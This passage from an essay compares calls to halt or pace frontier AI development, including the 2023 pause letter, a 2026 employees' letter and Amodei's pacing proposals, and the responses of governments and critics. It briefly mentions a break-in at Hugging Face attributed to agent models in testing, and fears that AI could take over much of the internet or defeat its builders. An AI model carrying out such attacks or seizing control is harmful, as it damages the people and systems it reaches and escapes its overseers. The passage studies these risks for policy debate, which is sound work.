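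Ending the halt would be hard as well. Somebody would have to judge when AI had become safe enough, which raises the survey's problem again, that there was no clear line between safe and dangerous research. Bourgon concedes that regulators may find this difficult. One alternative, which he credits to Soares, is to stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead enhance human intelligence, for example by emulating brains on computers. He says the risks would be far lower and success easier to recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave alignment to those smarter people. The idea is close to the uploading that Sotala and Yampolskiy had found promising, but a reader objected that it looked many decades away, while dangerous AI might be only a few years off. The halt would then have to last for decades, and Christiano worried that after any long restraint, several years of progress might happen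 at once.

### The calls to slow down

Other people have asked for less than this. In the spring of 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause. In October 2025 it organised a short statement on superintelligence. Employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026, and Amodei's essay followed in September. The requests and the beliefs behind them compare as follows:

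| Call | Who made it | What they ask for | Stated view of takeoff | Stated view of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and thousands of others | At least six months without training systems stronger than GPT-4 | None | Not even developers can reliably control the systems they are racing to build |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and public figures from left and right | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | None, beyond companies' aim of building it within a decade | Not yet shown to be possible |
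| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | American support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing the frontier | Automated research may speed progress up rapidly | Progress could outrun understanding and control |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive | Outside evaluators, then limits on pace agreed among democracies, then global coordination | AI has begun to improve itself, and progress has been drastically faster since the summer | Another year or two could greatly reduce the risk |

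Nobody paused in 2023. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, and in *TIME* he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He writes that slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

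The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported it as a call to slow AI development, but its signers ask only for the means to do so, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He reproduces a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Senior people signed at much higher rates.

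This modest wording let people with different views sign. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote beside his signature that the world was in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion, which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had in 2021. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Both could support something close to Bourgon's "off switch" of two years earlier. OpenAI also endorsed the effort, but spoke of a need to slow down "at some point in the future".

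Amodei went further and wanted to slow down now. His reasons were self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By slowing down, which he calls pacing, he means that training continues but companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

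In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

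Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks AI can be built safely nor how he would find out that he was wrong. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. This is a good question because the argument about authoritarian states would no longer apply, leaving only AI's benefits and Amodei's confidence in safety as arguments against a pause. Mowshowitz also reports that companies have given the new evaluators less than the promised "employee-like" access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

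### Who refuses a slowdown?

The two governments whose cooperation matters most reacted badly to Amodei's September essay. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins" and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given some grounds for that suspicion, since he wants to combine talks with tighter controls on the chips China can buy. These aims conflict, because a lead over China makes it safer for American companies to slow down but gives China less reason to agree to limits.

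Trump's answer is compatible with a fast takeoff. Someone who thinks that the first country to build powerful AI will win everything has a strong reason to race, if the country can control what it builds. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the stakes are that high but oppose racing, because they think the AI would win. Expecting a fast takeoff is therefore not enough to make someone support restraint, but it does have that effect on people who also doubt that alignment will be ready.

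According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers but would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from models in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic intervention because they expect AI's effects to spread slowly.

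### Time for institutions or time for engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor want governance because they think institutions have time to work, while Yudkowsky and Soares want it because they think engineers don't have time to finish making AI safe. Amodei, whose view falls between these, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves far faster than political institutions, yet he wants those institutions to give engineers a little more time.

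They disagree mainly over how much safety work remains. Suppose dangerous systems are three years away. If making them safe takes four more years of research, a slowdown of one or two years is enough. If it takes thirty, the same slowdown achieves almost nothing, and only a halt of nearly three decades would be enough. If dangerous effects instead emerged gradually over twenty years, governments could learn from small accidents and correct their rules. Nobody knows which of these cases is right, and a measure that suits one may be useless in another.

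Some measures are useful in all three cases. A register of chips would help both ordinary regulators and a treaty body trying to stop training altogether. Outside evaluators can find faults for engineers to fix and evidence that would persuade governments to stop a project. This is why people who disagree about most other things could sign the employees' letter.

Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what should happen after an evaluator finds something alarming. Amodei thinks the company should fix the fault, let outsiders confirm the repair, and continue. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the repair to hide the problem or to fail in a stronger system. The two sides also disagree about laws that begin with disclosure, such as California's SB 53. Such laws are a sensible first step if evidence from early incidents arrives in time to improve the rules, but they offer little protection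 if the first serious failure leaves no chance to learn from it.

They also disagree about companies that try to lead by example. Amodei thinks a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals more careful, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so the company draws others into a faster race in exchange for precautions that won't be enough.
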